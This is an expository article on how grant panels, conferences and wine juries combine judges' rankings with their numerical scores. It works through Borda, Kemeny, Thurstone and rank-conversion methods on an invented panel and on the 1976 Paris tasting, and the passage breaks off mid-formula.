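# Combining rankings and numerical scores from the same judges

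## What rankings and scores each record, and how one judge can give both

Grant committees, conference organisers and prize juries have to combine the opinions of several judges into one group judgement about a set of items, such as proposals, papers or photographs. Judges mainly report their opinions as scores or rankings. A score, often called a rating, is a number a judge gives one item on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 10. A ranking is a judge's ordering of the items from best to worst.

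Some organisers ask each judge for both a ranking and scores, hoping to learn more than either would tell them alone. They then need a way to combine the two, and a judge's ranking can disagree with their scores. Conference reviewing has no agreed procedure for this. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Integrating Rankings into Quantized Scores in Peer Review* that one committee member may use the rankings while another ignores them, which makes the outcome partly arbitrary.

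Researchers have combined rankings and scores in three ways. Conversion turns one kind of data into the other before aggregation, for instance by sorting each judge's scores into an order. Data fusion, which comes from information retrieval (the study of how to search documents and the web), uses a formula to merge several scored or ranked lists into one. Joint methods use scores and rankings together in a statistical model or an optimisation, without converting either. *A Unified Statistical Learning Model for Rankings and Scores* (Pearce and Erosheva, 2022) surveys the field along roughly these lines and proposes the first joint statistical model.

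### What a score records

The gap between two scores shows how far apart a judge considers the items. A judge who gives three proposals 9, 8 and 2 rates the first two as close and the last as far behind. A score also measures an item against a standard outside the set, so a judge can give the best of several poor proposals a 3. Gallo, Pearce and colleagues (2023), in *A new approach to grant review assessments*, stress that this matters to research funders, because rankings alone don't show whether any proposal is good enough to fund.

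Scores from different judges are comparable only if the judges use the scale alike, and often they do not. Miscalibration means differences in how judges use the scale, such as how lenient they are or how wide a range they use. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, give two examples on a scale from 0 to 1. In the first, a lenient reviewer never goes below 0.6 and a strict one never goes above 0.4. In the second, a moderate reviewer's 0.2 and 0.3 correspond to an extreme reviewer's 0.1 and 0.9. In their model, item $i$ has a value $x_i$ and judge $j$ reports $f_j(x_i)$, where $f_j$ can be any increasing function and can differ between judges. For a judge who is merely lenient, $f_j$ adds a constant to $x_i$.

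*Joint aggregation of cardinal and ordinal evaluations* (Hochbaum and Moreno-Centeno, 2021) reprints the marks that four judges gave to one paper in a 2007 student paper competition held by MSOM (Manufacturing and Service Operations Management). For its contribution to the field, one judge gave it 9 out of 10, which the written guidance equated with an average published paper in three leading journals. Another gave it 4.5, around the line between a minor and a major revision. The marks differed this much even though the guidance defined every number on the scale. Yet both judges ranked the paper first among those they had read. Because they had read different batches, they could have ranked it first and still disagreed about its quality, but a strict judge and a lenient one would produce the same pattern.

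Reviewers for the 2016 edition of NIPS, a large machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS, also had guidance. They scored each paper from 1 to 5 on four criteria, and a 3 was supposed to mean the top 30% of submissions. In *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process*, Shah, Tabibian and colleagues (2017) found that nearly 60% of the scores were 3 or higher. They note that the year's papers may have been unusually good, but that would explain the figure only if reviewers were comparing them with papers from earlier years. Inflated scores do little harm if all reviewers inflate them alike, because the comparison between papers stays the same, but they do harm when only some reviewers inflate them.

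Whole groups can also differ in this way. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, sorted 50,289 papers from another machine-learning conference, ICLR, into 219 research topics. Among 2026 papers with a score of about 5.0, the median gap in acceptance rate between two topics was 6.18 percentage points. This gap is not conclusive evidence of miscalibration, because acceptance also depends on who makes the final decision, and papers with equal scores may differ in quality.

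Scores also produce ties, a weakness unrelated to differences between judges. Organisers keep scales short because people are poor at expressing opinions in fine numerical steps, but on a short scale different opinions can end up as the same score. At NIPS 2016, two papers scored by the same reviewer received equal scores on any given criterion more than 30% of the time. Ties were even more common among the stronger papers, where the decisions are hard. Longer scales can still produce ties. *Ranking versus rating in peer review of research grant applications* (Tamblyn, Girard and colleagues, 2023) examined a Canadian Institutes of Health Research programme in which reviewers graded applicants on four criteria worth up to 112 points in total. Each reviewer had between 5 and 20 applications, and 84% of the reviewers had at least one tie to break.

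### What a ranking records

A ranking needs no scale. It records which item in each pair the judge considers better, so a ranking of $n$ items implies $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, or six for four items. Wang and Shi (2025) observe in *From Authors to Reviewers* that leniency or harshness that shifts all of a reviewer's scores by the same amount does not change that reviewer's order. The same holds for any of the increasing functions in Wang and Shah's definition. Differences of taste and mistakes can still affect rankings.

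A ranking does not record the size of the gaps between items. Pearce (2023) explains in *Methods for the Statistical Analysis of Preferences* that the order A, B, C doesn't show whether A and B are nearly equal or whether C is very poor. A strict ranking also forces the judge to separate items that seem equally good or are hard to compare. Liu and colleagues give the example of two borderline papers, one with an incomplete evaluation and the other with narrow applicability. A reviewer who has to order them will do so, but the order may mean very little.

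Long lists are tiring to order, so organisers often ask for a partial ranking, in which the judge orders only the top few. Each of these counts as better than every item outside the top few, but the order of the rest is unknown. A top three out of ten items gives the order of 24 of the 45 pairs. Pearce uses a separate term, incomplete ranking, for cases where a judge never saw some of the items. For example, each conference reviewer reads only a handful of papers, and their ranking gives no information about the others.

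### Where the same judges give both

The settings differ in when judges rank and how much the ranking depends on the scores. In 2020, a grant panel run by the American Institute of Biological Sciences scored all the proposals, and then each judge privately picked a top six. The Canadian programme sorted each reviewer's applications by score and asked the reviewer to adjust the order and break the ties, so each ranking started from the order of the scores. The NIPS 2016 organisers asked for rankings after the reviews were in but before announcing decisions. They received rankings from 2,189 reviewers and did not use them to choose papers. The 2007 student prize collected both rankings and scores from 63 judges, who each read three to five of the 58 papers.

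Crowdsourcing, in which researchers pay many people online for small tasks, provides an example where the right answer is known. In *Enhancing Collective Estimates by Aggregating Cardinal and Ordinal Inputs*, Kemmer, Yoo and colleagues (2020) had 300 workers rank small sets of images by the number of dots in each and then estimate those numbers. For the estimates, the workers saw the images again one at a time in random order, so that they would not simply follow their rankings.

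In other schemes, the scores and the rankings come from different people. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, by Su and Su, describes how ICML 2026, another machine-learning conference, asks authors with several submissions to rank their own papers and compares those rankings with the reviewers' scores. A mismatch there means that an author and a reviewer disagree, whereas a judge who gives both rankings and scores contradicts themselves if they rank two items in the opposite order from their scores.

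Looking only for the clearest contradictions, Shah and colleagues found 55 pairs of papers, from 44 reviewers, in which a reviewer scored one paper higher on all four criteria but ranked it lower. Carelessness may explain some of these, but Gallo and colleagues argue that a person can give both answers without being irrational, because the tasks differ. Judges score a proposal against a mental reference group that may not include the rival proposal, whereas ranking the two requires comparing them directly. The US National Institutes of Health tells its reviewers not to compare applications when they score. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) makes the related argument that, in ordinary judgement, people do not compare two things by scoring each and then checking which score is higher.

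### A worked panel

An invented example with three judges and four items illustrates these effects. Scores run from 0 to 10, and higher is better.

| | A | B | C | D | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 7 | B, A, D, C |
| Judge 2 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 1 | A, C, B, D |
| Judge 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 3 | B, A, C, D |
| Mean score | 7.67 | 6.33 | 6.33 | 3.67 | |

The judges use the scale differently. Judge 1's scores range from 7 to 9, Judge 2's from 1 to 10, and Judge 3's from 3 to 6. A 7 is Judge 1's lowest score, but it is higher than any score Judge 3 gives.

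The rankings add information the scores lack. Judge 1 gives C and D the same score but ranks D higher, and Judge 3 gives B and C the same score but ranks B higher. Judge 3 also contradicts himself by scoring C at 6 and A at 5 but ranking A above C.

A has the highest mean score, 7.67 against 6.33 for B. But Judges 1 and 3, a majority of the panel, both rank B above A.

Two standard rules turn several rankings into one group result. The Borda count gives points by position, with 0 for last place, 1 for the next, and so on, and adds them up over the judges. If judge $k$ puts item $i$ in place $r_k(i)$, with 1 for the best, the total is

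$$\text{Borda}(i) = \sum_k \bigl(n - r_k(i)\bigr).$$

Item A gets 2, 3 and 2 points, and B gets 3, 1 and 3, so they tie at 7. C gets 3 points in total and D gets 1.

The other rule needs a measure of how far apart two rankings are. The Kendall distance is the number of item pairs that the two rankings order oppositely. For four items it runs from 0, for identical rankings, to 6, for exact reversal. Judges 1 and 3 are at distance 1, since they differ only over C and D. Judges 2 and 3 are at distance 2, and Judges 1 and 2 at distance 3. The Kemeny consensus is the ranking with the smallest total Kendall distance to the judges' rankings:

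$$\pi^* = \arg\min_{\pi} \sum_k d(\pi, \pi_k),$$

where $\pi_k$ is judge $k$'s ranking and $d$ is the Kendall distance. Finding it is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of items. With four items there are just 24 orders to try, and here a short argument replaces the search. The judges agree unanimously on three pairs: A beats C, A beats D, and B beats D. On the other three they split two to one, for B over A, B over C, and C over D. Any group ranking must therefore disagree with at least one judge on each of the split pairs, so its total distance is at least 3. The order B, A, C, D sides with the majority on all six pairs and reaches exactly 3. Every other order has to go against some majority and ends up with 4 or more, so B, A, C, D is the Kemeny consensus.

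The mean score, the Borda count and the Kemeny consensus thus give three different answers about A and B because they give different weight to Judge 2's preference for A. Judges 1 and 3 each put B ahead of A by one point and one place, while Judge 2 puts A ahead by six points. In the mean score, that six-point lead outweighs the two one-point leads. In the Borda count, Judge 2's preference counts as a lead of two places, because C is ranked between A and B, and this exactly cancels the other judges' leads. Without C, Judge 2's lead would be one place and B would win by 5 points to 4. In the Kemeny consensus, Judge 2's preference counts as one reversed pair against two. The table doesn't show whether Judge 2 strongly prefers A or just uses the whole scale.

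## The case for converting scores into rankings

Because nobody can tell what Judge 2's six-point lead for A means, supporters of conversion conclude that the panel should ignore its size. They turn each judge's scores into a ranking, discard the scores, and aggregate these rankings with any the judges gave directly.

### Why only the order is safe to pool

In the 1930s Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could show whether one person's satisfaction was greater than another's, so economists had no scientific basis for adding up satisfaction across people. Kenneth Arrow took a similar view in 1951, when he founded modern social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. His voting rules use only each person's ranking. Applied to judges, this reasoning implies that if two judges' scores have no common unit, their average does not measure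 anything.

In Wang and Shah's model, each judge reports an item's value through an unknown increasing function. Suppose an organiser wants a rule whose result doesn't depend on what these functions are. Any two sets of scores that put the items in the same order could come from one judge's opinions reported through two different functions, so the rule must give the same result for both. It can therefore use only the order of each judge's scores.

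The result of averaging can change even when every judge's order stays the same. If Judge 2 had given A, B, C and D the scores 7, 5, 6 and 4 instead of 10, 4, 6 and 1, the order would be the same, but A would tie with B on a mean of 6.67 instead of winning. A judge who spreads scores widely has more influence on the totals than one who keeps them close together. *Wine stars and bars* (2025), a paper on wine judging, calls this the range effect.

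An organiser could instead keep the numbers and correct them. The simplest corrections estimate each judge's leniency, or both leniency and range. Sorting a judge's scores requires no such estimates, which are based on little data when a reviewer reads only a handful of papers. The real differences between judges may also be more complicated than either correction allows. Wang and Shah cite John Langford, a programme chair of the ICML 2012 conference, who tried normalising reviewers' scores and generally found it "significantly harmful".

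### Sorting, ties and totals

For the panel in the worked example, Judge 1's scores give the order B, A, then C and D tied. Judge 2's scores give A, C, B, D. Judge 3's scores give B and C tied, then A, then D.

The organiser needs a rule for ties. One option is shared places, where tied items split the points for the places they occupy equally. Judge 1's C and D tie for the last two places, worth 1 and 0 points in the Borda count, so each gets 0.5. Judge 3's B and C tie for the places worth 3 and 2 points, so each gets 2.5.

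| Borda points | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1's sorted scores | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Judge 2's sorted scores | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Judge 3's sorted scores | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Total from scores | 6 | 6.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Total from the judges' own rankings | 7 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Both | 13 | 13.5 | 8 | 1.5 |

B wins by half a point, although A had the higher mean score. Adding the two totals gives a judge's sorted scores and ranking equal weight, which is the organiser's choice and does not follow from the data.

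The panel could also break ties at random, with one coin toss for each of its two ties. If Judge 3's toss favours B, B beats A by 7 points to 6 on the sorted scores. If it favours C, A and B tie on 6, and Judge 1's toss decides whether C joins them on 6 or stays on 5. On average, random tie-breaking gives the same totals as shared places, but the panel decides only once, so its result can depend on the tosses.

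The organiser could also let the judges' own rankings break the ties, much as the Canadian grant programme asked its reviewers to do. The totals from the scores are then 6 for A, 7 for B, 4 for C and 1 for D. B's lead over A therefore ranges from zero to one point, depending on how the organiser treats two ties. Pearce and Erosheva make the general objection that the choice of conversion procedure can affect the result.

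### The 1976 Paris wine tasting

A wine competition shows what conversion can change. On 24 May 1976, the wine merchant Steven Spurrier and his colleague Patricia Gallagher held a blind tasting in Paris of four red wines from Bordeaux and six from California. Nine French experts scored each wine from 0 to 20, and the organisers added up the scores. The 1973 Cabernet Sauvignon from Stag's Leap Wine Cellars in California came first. Spurrier and Gallagher also scored the wines, but their scores did not count.

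In *Analyzing a wine tasting statistically* (1999), Ashenfelter and Quandt reanalysed the tasting and argued that the tasters should have ranked the wines, which would have given every judge the same influence. Judges who used a wider range of marks could have had more influence on the result. The magazine editor Odette Kahn used marks from 2 to 15, while the restaurateur Raymond Olivier stayed between 8 and 14.

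Gergaud, Ginsburgh and Moreno-Ternero (2022) report in *Tracking the wines of the Judgment of Paris over time* that converting the marks into ranks changed the order slightly but left Stag's Leap first. They also cite a 2009 analysis by Hulkower in which Château Haut-Brion won under the Borda count. The results differ because the two analyses count different people as judges. Gergaud and colleagues reprint every mark, and the table compares means with Borda totals for the top four wines, using shared places for ties.

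| | Mean, 9 official judges | Borda, 9 official judges | Mean, all 11 | Borda, all 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag's Leap | 14.17 | 57.5 | 14.14 | 69 |
| Mouton-Rothschild | 14.00 | 53 | 14.09 | 67 |
| Haut-Brion | 13.94 | 60 | 13.23 | 61 |
| Montrose | 13.56 | 57 | 13.64 | 68.5 |

With all eleven judges, converting the scores into rankings moves Montrose above Mouton-Rothschild and leaves Stag's Leap first by half a point. With only the nine official judges, it changes the winner from Stag's Leap to Haut-Brion. Five of the nine gave Haut-Brion the higher mark, by 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0.5 points. Three gave Stag's Leap the higher mark, by 3, 2.5 and 4 points, and one marked the two wines equal. Stag's Leap won on marks because its three supporters preferred it by larger margins, even though more judges preferred Haut-Brion. Haut-Brion loses its lead when Spurrier and Gallagher are included because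 they ranked it last and ninth.

Ranks do not give all opinions equal weight either. Michel Dovaz of the Wine Institute of France gave Haut-Brion 12 and Stag's Leap 10, a gap that became five places because he gave several other wines marks between or equal to those two. Claude Dubois-Millot preferred Stag's Leap by 2.5 points, which became only one and a half places. As on the worked panel, the weight of a preference in the Borda count depends on how many other items the judge places between or level with the two.

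The tasting cannot show which method picked the better wine. Gergaud and colleagues collected later expert ratings of other vintages of the ten wines and adjusted them for the average quality of each region's vintage. Haut-Brion came first and Stag's Leap eighth, but the 1973 Stag's Leap may have been unusually good. The original margin was also small. If one judge, Christian Vannequé, had given Stag's Leap 15 instead of 16.5, it would have tied with Mouton-Rothschild.

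### When comparisons are more accurate than scores

An obvious objection to conversion is that the order alone cannot be more informative than the scores, which contain both the order and the gaps. The formal version of this is the data processing inequality from information theory, which states that processing data cannot add information about what produced it. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, argue that the objection fails for direct comparisons, because these are new judgements and not processed scores.

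The researchers compared the two kinds of question in seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing website. For each task, 100 workers were asked either to give numbers or to say which of two items had the larger number. The researchers converted the numerical answers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger, and counted a tie as half an error. Two tasks, rating advertising taglines and rating the relevance of search results, had no right answer, so their error is the rate at which workers disagreed with each other.

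| Task | Error, direct comparisons | Error, converted scores | Median time, comparisons | Median time, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
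| Taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

In every task, direct comparisons took less time than scoring and had fewer errors than converted scores. For distances between cities, the converted scores were barely better than guessing. These results support asking judges for rankings more than they support converting their scores. An organiser who has only scores cannot match the accuracy of direct comparisons by sorting those scores.

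The evidence comes from workers who earned 20 cents a task, and it may not apply to careful experts. Wang and Shah expect scores to agree with rankings when reviewers spend a lot of time on each item, as in peer review.

A single comparison still gives only one bit of information, which of two items is better, while a score can take many values. Shah and colleagues therefore asked which format gives the better estimate of the items' qualities when an organiser pools many answers. In their model, item $j$ has a quality $w_j$, and a score for it is $w_j$ plus noise with variance $\sigma_c^2$. A comparison of items $j$ and $k$ favours $j$ if $w_j - w_k$ plus noise with variance $\sigma_o^2$ is positive. This is Thurstone's model, a standard model of comparisons from the 1920s. The noise in both scores and comparisons is normally distributed and independent each time.

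The organiser collects $n$ answers about $d$ items, spread evenly over the items or over the pairs. For each format, Shah and colleagues consider the minimax error, which is the error of the best possible estimation method in its worst case. For scores, the average squared error per item is exactly

$$\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}.$$

For comparisons they could only prove that it lies between two limits, when $n$ is large enough:

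$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}, \qquad \kappa = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{2B}{\sigma_o}\right)\left(1-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{2B}{\sigma_o}\right)\right).$$

Here $B$ is the largest absolute value a quality can have, and $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Comparisons are certain to be better if $\sigma_c^2$ is greater than $5\sigma_o^2/\kappa^2$, and scores are certain to be better if it is less than $0.0008\,\kappa\,\sigma_o^2$. Neither condition involves $n$ or $d$, so collecting more answers or judging more items does not change which format is better. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* states the result in the same form, with different constants.

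Since $\kappa$ is always below one quarter, the theorem guarantees that comparisons are better only if the variance of the noise in scores is more than 80 times that in comparisons, and often the threshold is far higher. It guarantees that scores are better only if the variance of their noise is less than 0.0002 times that in comparisons. Most real cases probably lie in between, where the theorem doesn't settle which is better. The model also omits miscalibration, because it treats the noise in each score as independent, so no judge is consistently lenient. It therefore covers only careless errors, and the argument about a common unit needs separate support.

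Shah and colleagues advise collecting a few answers in each format to questions with known answers and measuring the noise. They also compared the formats on three of their tasks by repeatedly drawing five workers who had given scores and five who had given comparisons. They estimated the right answers from each group without converting the scores, and rescaled all the estimates to run from −1 to 1. For distances, the mean squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores. For piano notes, it was 0.444 with comparisons and 0.508 with scores. For spelling mistakes, where the two formats had similar error rates, it was 0.358 with comparisons and 0.350 with scores, a negligible difference given how much the results varied between draws.

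Comparisons recovered the order better than scores on all three tasks, as measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for exact reversal. For distances, tau was 0.547 with comparisons and 0.085 with scores, and for spelling mistakes it was 0.277 with comparisons and 0.129 with scores. So for tasks like these, comparisons seem the better choice if a panel only needs an order. If it needs the sizes of the gaps, the better choice depends on the noise.

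Comparisons have a further weakness when each judge sees only some of the items, as at a conference. The organiser can estimate all the qualities together only if the comparisons connect every item to every other, directly or through a chain, and the estimates can still be inaccurate if there are few connections. Shah and colleagues consider two groups of items with many comparisons inside each group and a single pair linking them. Their bound on the total squared error grows with the cube of the number of items in this case, but with the square when comparisons are spread over all pairs. A conference whose reviewers rarely read outside their own area resembles the first case, so rankings would place its papers well within each area but poorly across areas.

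### What coarse scores lose

Short scales create ties, and sorting the scores cannot recover the order of tied items. Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025), in *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, measure the size of this problem. In their model, each item has a hidden quality between 0 and 1, and each judge has a hidden threshold, approving every item above it and rejecting the rest. All the judges agree on the true order and never make mistakes, so any difficulty in recovering that order comes only from the coarse scale.

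A judge's answers separate two items only if that judge's threshold falls between them. The first judge splits the items into two groups, and each later judge can split one more group, so $m$ judges produce at most $m+1$ groups. Some items will by chance be almost equal in quality, and a threshold will rarely fall between them, so the average number of judges needed for a complete order is infinite.

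Villemaud and colleagues therefore ask how close to the true order the organiser can get. They use the Spearman footrule, which adds up how many places each item is away from its place in another order. When there are many more judges than items, the largest footrule distance between two orders that both fit the answers is on average about

$$\frac{2n^2}{m}\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\left(\frac{f_X(Y)}{f_Y(Y)}\right)^{2}\right]$$

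for $n$ items and $m$ judges. Here $Y$ is a random judge's threshold, $f_X$ describes how the items' qualities are distributed and $f_Y$ how the thresholds are. The last factor is 1 if the two distributions are the same and larger if they differ, for example if many items are crowded together in a range where few judges have their thresholds. With 100 items and a factor of 1, it takes about 10,000 judges to bring the distance down to 2, which is the effect of swapping one pair of neighbours. A standard sorting method would need fewer than 600 comparisons to find the whole order.

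This overstates the problem for most panels, because a scale from 0 to 10 gives each judge up to ten thresholds instead of one. On the worked panel, only two of the 18 pairs that the judges scored are tied. But the information is lost when the judge writes down the score, so neither averaging the scores nor converting them into rankings can recover it. Asking the judge to rank the items can recover it, which is again an argument for collecting rankings rather than converting scores.

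### Scores can beat rankings even without a common unit

Wang and Shah challenge the central claim that only the order is useful when judges' scales are arbitrary. They begin with two items and two reviewers, and a coin toss decides which reviewer scores which item. Each ranking contains a single item, so the rankings provide no information, and an organiser who uses only them has to guess, with a 50% chance of being right. An adversary who knows the organiser's method may choose any increasing functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ for the two reviewers.

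No fixed rule is certain to do better than guessing. Choosing the item with the higher score fails if one reviewer always scores higher than the other, because the choice then depends only on who reviewed which item. Any other fixed rule must sometimes choose the item with the lower score. Some combination of item qualities and scoring functions produces those same scores and makes the higher-scored item the better one, and the rule is then wrong at least half the time.

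Wang and Shah's method is random instead. If the two items score $y_1$ and $y_2$, it chooses the one with the higher score with probability

$$\frac{1 + w(|y_1 - y_2|)}{2},$$

where $w$ is any strictly increasing function with values from 0 up to, but not including, 1, such as $w(t) = t/(1+t)$. The bigger the gap, the more likely the method is to choose the higher score.

The lenient Judge 1 and the strict Judge 3 from the worked panel show why this works. Suppose A really is better than D, as both judges believe, and each judge scores only one of them. If Judge 1 scores A and Judge 3 scores D, A gets 8 and D gets 3. The gap is 5, so the method chooses A with probability 11/12. If Judge 1 scores D and Judge 3 scores A, D gets 7 and A gets 5, but the gap is only 2, so the method still chooses A with probability 1/6. The two assignments are equally likely, so the overall probability of choosing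 A is 13/24, or about 54%.

The general proof uses the same fact. Suppose item 1, of value $x_1$, is better than item 2, of value $x_2$. If reviewer 1 scores item 1, that item's lead is $f_1(x_1) - f_2(x_2)$, which is negative if item 2 gets the higher score. If reviewer 1 scores item 2 instead, item 2's lead is $f_1(x_2) - f_2(x_1)$. Subtracting the second lead from the first gives

$$\bigl[f_1(x_1) - f_1(x_2)\bigr] + \bigl[f_2(x_1) - f_2(x_2)\bigr].$$

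Each bracket is how much higher one reviewer would score the better item, so both are positive. The better item's lead is always the larger of the two, whatever the functions are. A larger lead gives an item a better chance of winning, so the better item wins more than half the time. Wang and Shah also prove the result for scores with random noise.

This is consistent with the earlier argument that a rule unaffected by the judges' functions can use only the order. The random method's chance of success changes with those functions, but it always stays above 50%.

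The result extends to longer lists, where each reviewer scores one random pair and some pairs go unreviewed. The method first finds an order that fits all the reviewers' comparisons, then uses scores from different reviewers to decide some of the neighbouring pairs that the comparisons leave open. If every order is equally likely beforehand to be the true one, this method has a better chance of recovering the whole order than any method that uses only rankings.

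The theorem disproves the claim that scores with arbitrary scales contain nothing beyond their order, but its practical value is limited. It guarantees some advantage over guessing but no minimum amount, and the advantage can be tiny if the judges' scales are extreme. In one of Wang and Shah's simulations, the true values lay between 0 and 1 and one of two reviewers always added 1. The best setting of the method made about 9% fewer errors than guessing, which means it was right about 54.5% of the time. With the same setting and perfectly calibrated reviewers, it was right about 62.5% of the time, whereas choosing the higher score would always have been right. In the simulations with longer lists, the improvement shrank as the number of items grew.

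A funding panel might also struggle to justify a method that sometimes randomly ranks a lower-scored proposal above a higher-scored one. The method's advantage comes from pairs that no reviewer compared, and there are no such pairs if every judge scores every item without ties.

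## The case for converting rankings into scores

Supporters of converting rankings into scores give each place in a judge's ranking a number and combine these numbers with the judges' scores, usually by adding or averaging. They accept that judges use scales differently, but would rather correct for this, for example by normalising each judge's scores, than discard the scores.

### What organisers gain from scores

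Sorting scores discards the gaps between them. Liu and colleagues compare a reviewer who gives two papers 8 and 3 with one who gives them 4 and 3. Both reviewers rank the papers in the same order, but the first clearly favours one paper and the second thinks little of either.

Sorting scores into rankings also discards their absolute level, which a funder with a minimum standard needs. Suppose the judges on the worked panel had halved every score. A's mean would fall from 7.67 to 3.83, and a funder with a threshold of 5 would reject all four items. The judges' rankings, the Borda count and the Kemeny consensus would not change.

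A threshold is only fair if a given score means the same thing for every item. Xu and colleagues found that a paper's topic helped to predict whether ICLR accepted it, even after they accounted for its score and the year. At most, the figures for two topics at the same score differed by a factor of eight, though they stress that this gap is not typical. A fixed threshold is therefore easier to defend on a small panel where every judge scores every item than at a large conference.

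Organisations also have procedures built around scores, which they commonly summarise with a mean or median, as Pearce and Erosheva note. At machine-learning conferences, each paper typically receives three to five scores, and the reviewing website OpenReview displays the average prominently (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Rejoinder*). Area chairs, the senior reviewers who each oversee a group of papers, sort their papers by the lowest, highest or average score, or by the spread. Rankings don't fit into a table sorted this way. When the ICML 2021 conference collected them, area chairs saw strings of paper numbers, with asterisks in place of papers that other chairs were handling. Averages are also easy to explain to a rejected applicant.

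There is some evidence that finer scores contain useful information. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) had 39 people answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale. They used some people's answers to predict the distribution of the others' answers. With the answers reduced to yes or no, a trained model did barely better than a simple method based on the share of people giving each answer. With a five-point scale, the model needed about 44% fewer people to match the simple method. The study did not involve rankings, and the benefit of the finer scale came partly from a method that is harder to explain than an average.

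### Turning places into numbers

A ranking contains no gaps, so every conversion has to get them from somewhere. The simplest assumption is that the steps between places are equal. On a scale from 0 to 10, the item in place $r$ of $n$ gets

$$v_r = 10\cdot\frac{n-r}{n-1},$$

which gives 10, 6.67, 3.33 and 0 for four items. This is the Borda count multiplied by a constant, so the Borda count is itself a conversion of rankings into scores.

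Rank-order-centroid weights, which come from decision analysis, give the top places larger steps. They treat a judge's opinions as shares of a fixed total, so that the shares add up to 1 and never increase from one place to the next. If every set of shares that fits the ranking is equally likely, the average share for place $r$ is

$$w_r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=r}^{n}\frac{1}{k}.$$

For four items, the weights are 0.521, 0.271, 0.146 and 0.063. The gap between first and second place is 0.250, about three times the gap of 0.083 between third and fourth.

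Equally spaced scores and rank-order-centroid weights can both be presented as assuming nothing beyond the order. If a judge's opinions are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, the average values of the best, second-best and later items are equally spaced. If the opinions must add up to a fixed total, the averages are the rank-order-centroid weights. There is no way to tell from a ranking which assumption is right.

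Thurstone scaling estimates the gaps from disagreement between judges. In Thurstone's model of noisy comparisons, judges who compare two items of nearly equal quality often disagree, while judges who compare very different items rarely do. If a share $p_{ij}$ of the judges prefers item $i$ to item $j$, the estimated gap is

$$w_i - w_j = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{ij}),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in a comparison and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. On the worked panel, two of the three judges prefer B to A, which puts B ahead by $0.43\sigma$. All three prefer A to C, which makes that gap infinite.

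One fix is to add half a vote to each side of every pair, so that a unanimous 3–0 counts as 3.5 out of 4. Averaging each item's gaps to all four items, including a gap of zero to itself, then gives A 0.50, B 0.45, C −0.29 and D −0.65, in units of $\sigma$. A comes out ahead of B because the panel unanimously prefers A to both C and D, whereas one judge ranks C above B. Thurstone scaling needs many judges, and it places two items far apart when every judge can see a small difference between them, such as one photograph being slightly sharper than another.

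Another conversion, reassignment, takes the gaps between items from the judge's own scores. The judge's first-ranked item gets that judge's best score, the second-ranked item gets the second-best score, and so on. Judge 3 ranked the items B, A, C, D but gave A a 5 and C a 6. Reassignment swaps those two scores, which removes the contradiction, and leaves B at 6 and D at 3. Judges 1 and 2 keep their scores because those already fit their rankings.

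The table gives the converted totals for the worked panel. The rank-order-centroid weights are multiplied by a constant so that first place is worth 10.

| Converted totals | A | B | C | D | A's lead over B after adding the original scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps | 23.3 | 23.3 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Rank-order-centroid weights | 20.4 | 22.8 | 9.2 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| Reassignment | 24 | 19 | 18 | 11 | 9 |

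The same three rankings produce a tie, a win for B or a win for A, depending on how they are converted into scores. When the original scores are added, A wins each time, leading B by 47 to 38 under reassignment. Converting the scores into rankings instead gave B the win by 13.5 points to 13, so the winner here depends on the direction of conversion.

A's lead is largest under reassignment because this conversion keeps each judge's scale. Judge 2's six-point preference for A counts once in the original scores and again in the converted ones. If that gap only reflects Judge 2's habit of using the whole scale, reassignment doubles the habit's effect. The other two conversions give every judge the same range, but they lose the absolute level of the scores. For example, Judge 3's favourite gets 10 even though Judge 3 gave no item more than 6.

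### Adjusting a reviewer's own scores

Liu and colleagues let a ranking change a reviewer's scores only slightly. They treat a whole-number score as a rounded version of a finer opinion, so a 7 could stand for anything from 6.5 to 7.5. Their method uses the ranking and the other reviewers' scores to choose a value within that range.

The method produces an adjusted score for each review and leaves the decision about each paper to people. Liu and colleagues chose this because area chairs also consider the text of the reviews, the authors' replies and the discussion. They also did not want to assume that each paper has a true quality, since reviewing is partly subjective.

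Let $z_{ki}$ be reviewer $k$'s score for paper $i$, $y_{ki}$ the adjusted score, and $\bar y_i$ the mean of the adjusted scores for paper $i$. The method chooses the adjusted scores that minimise

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{k}\left(y_{ki}-\bar y_i\right)^2+\lambda\sum_{i}\sum_{k}\left(y_{ki}-z_{ki}\right)^2,$$

where the sums cover only the papers that each reviewer read, subject to

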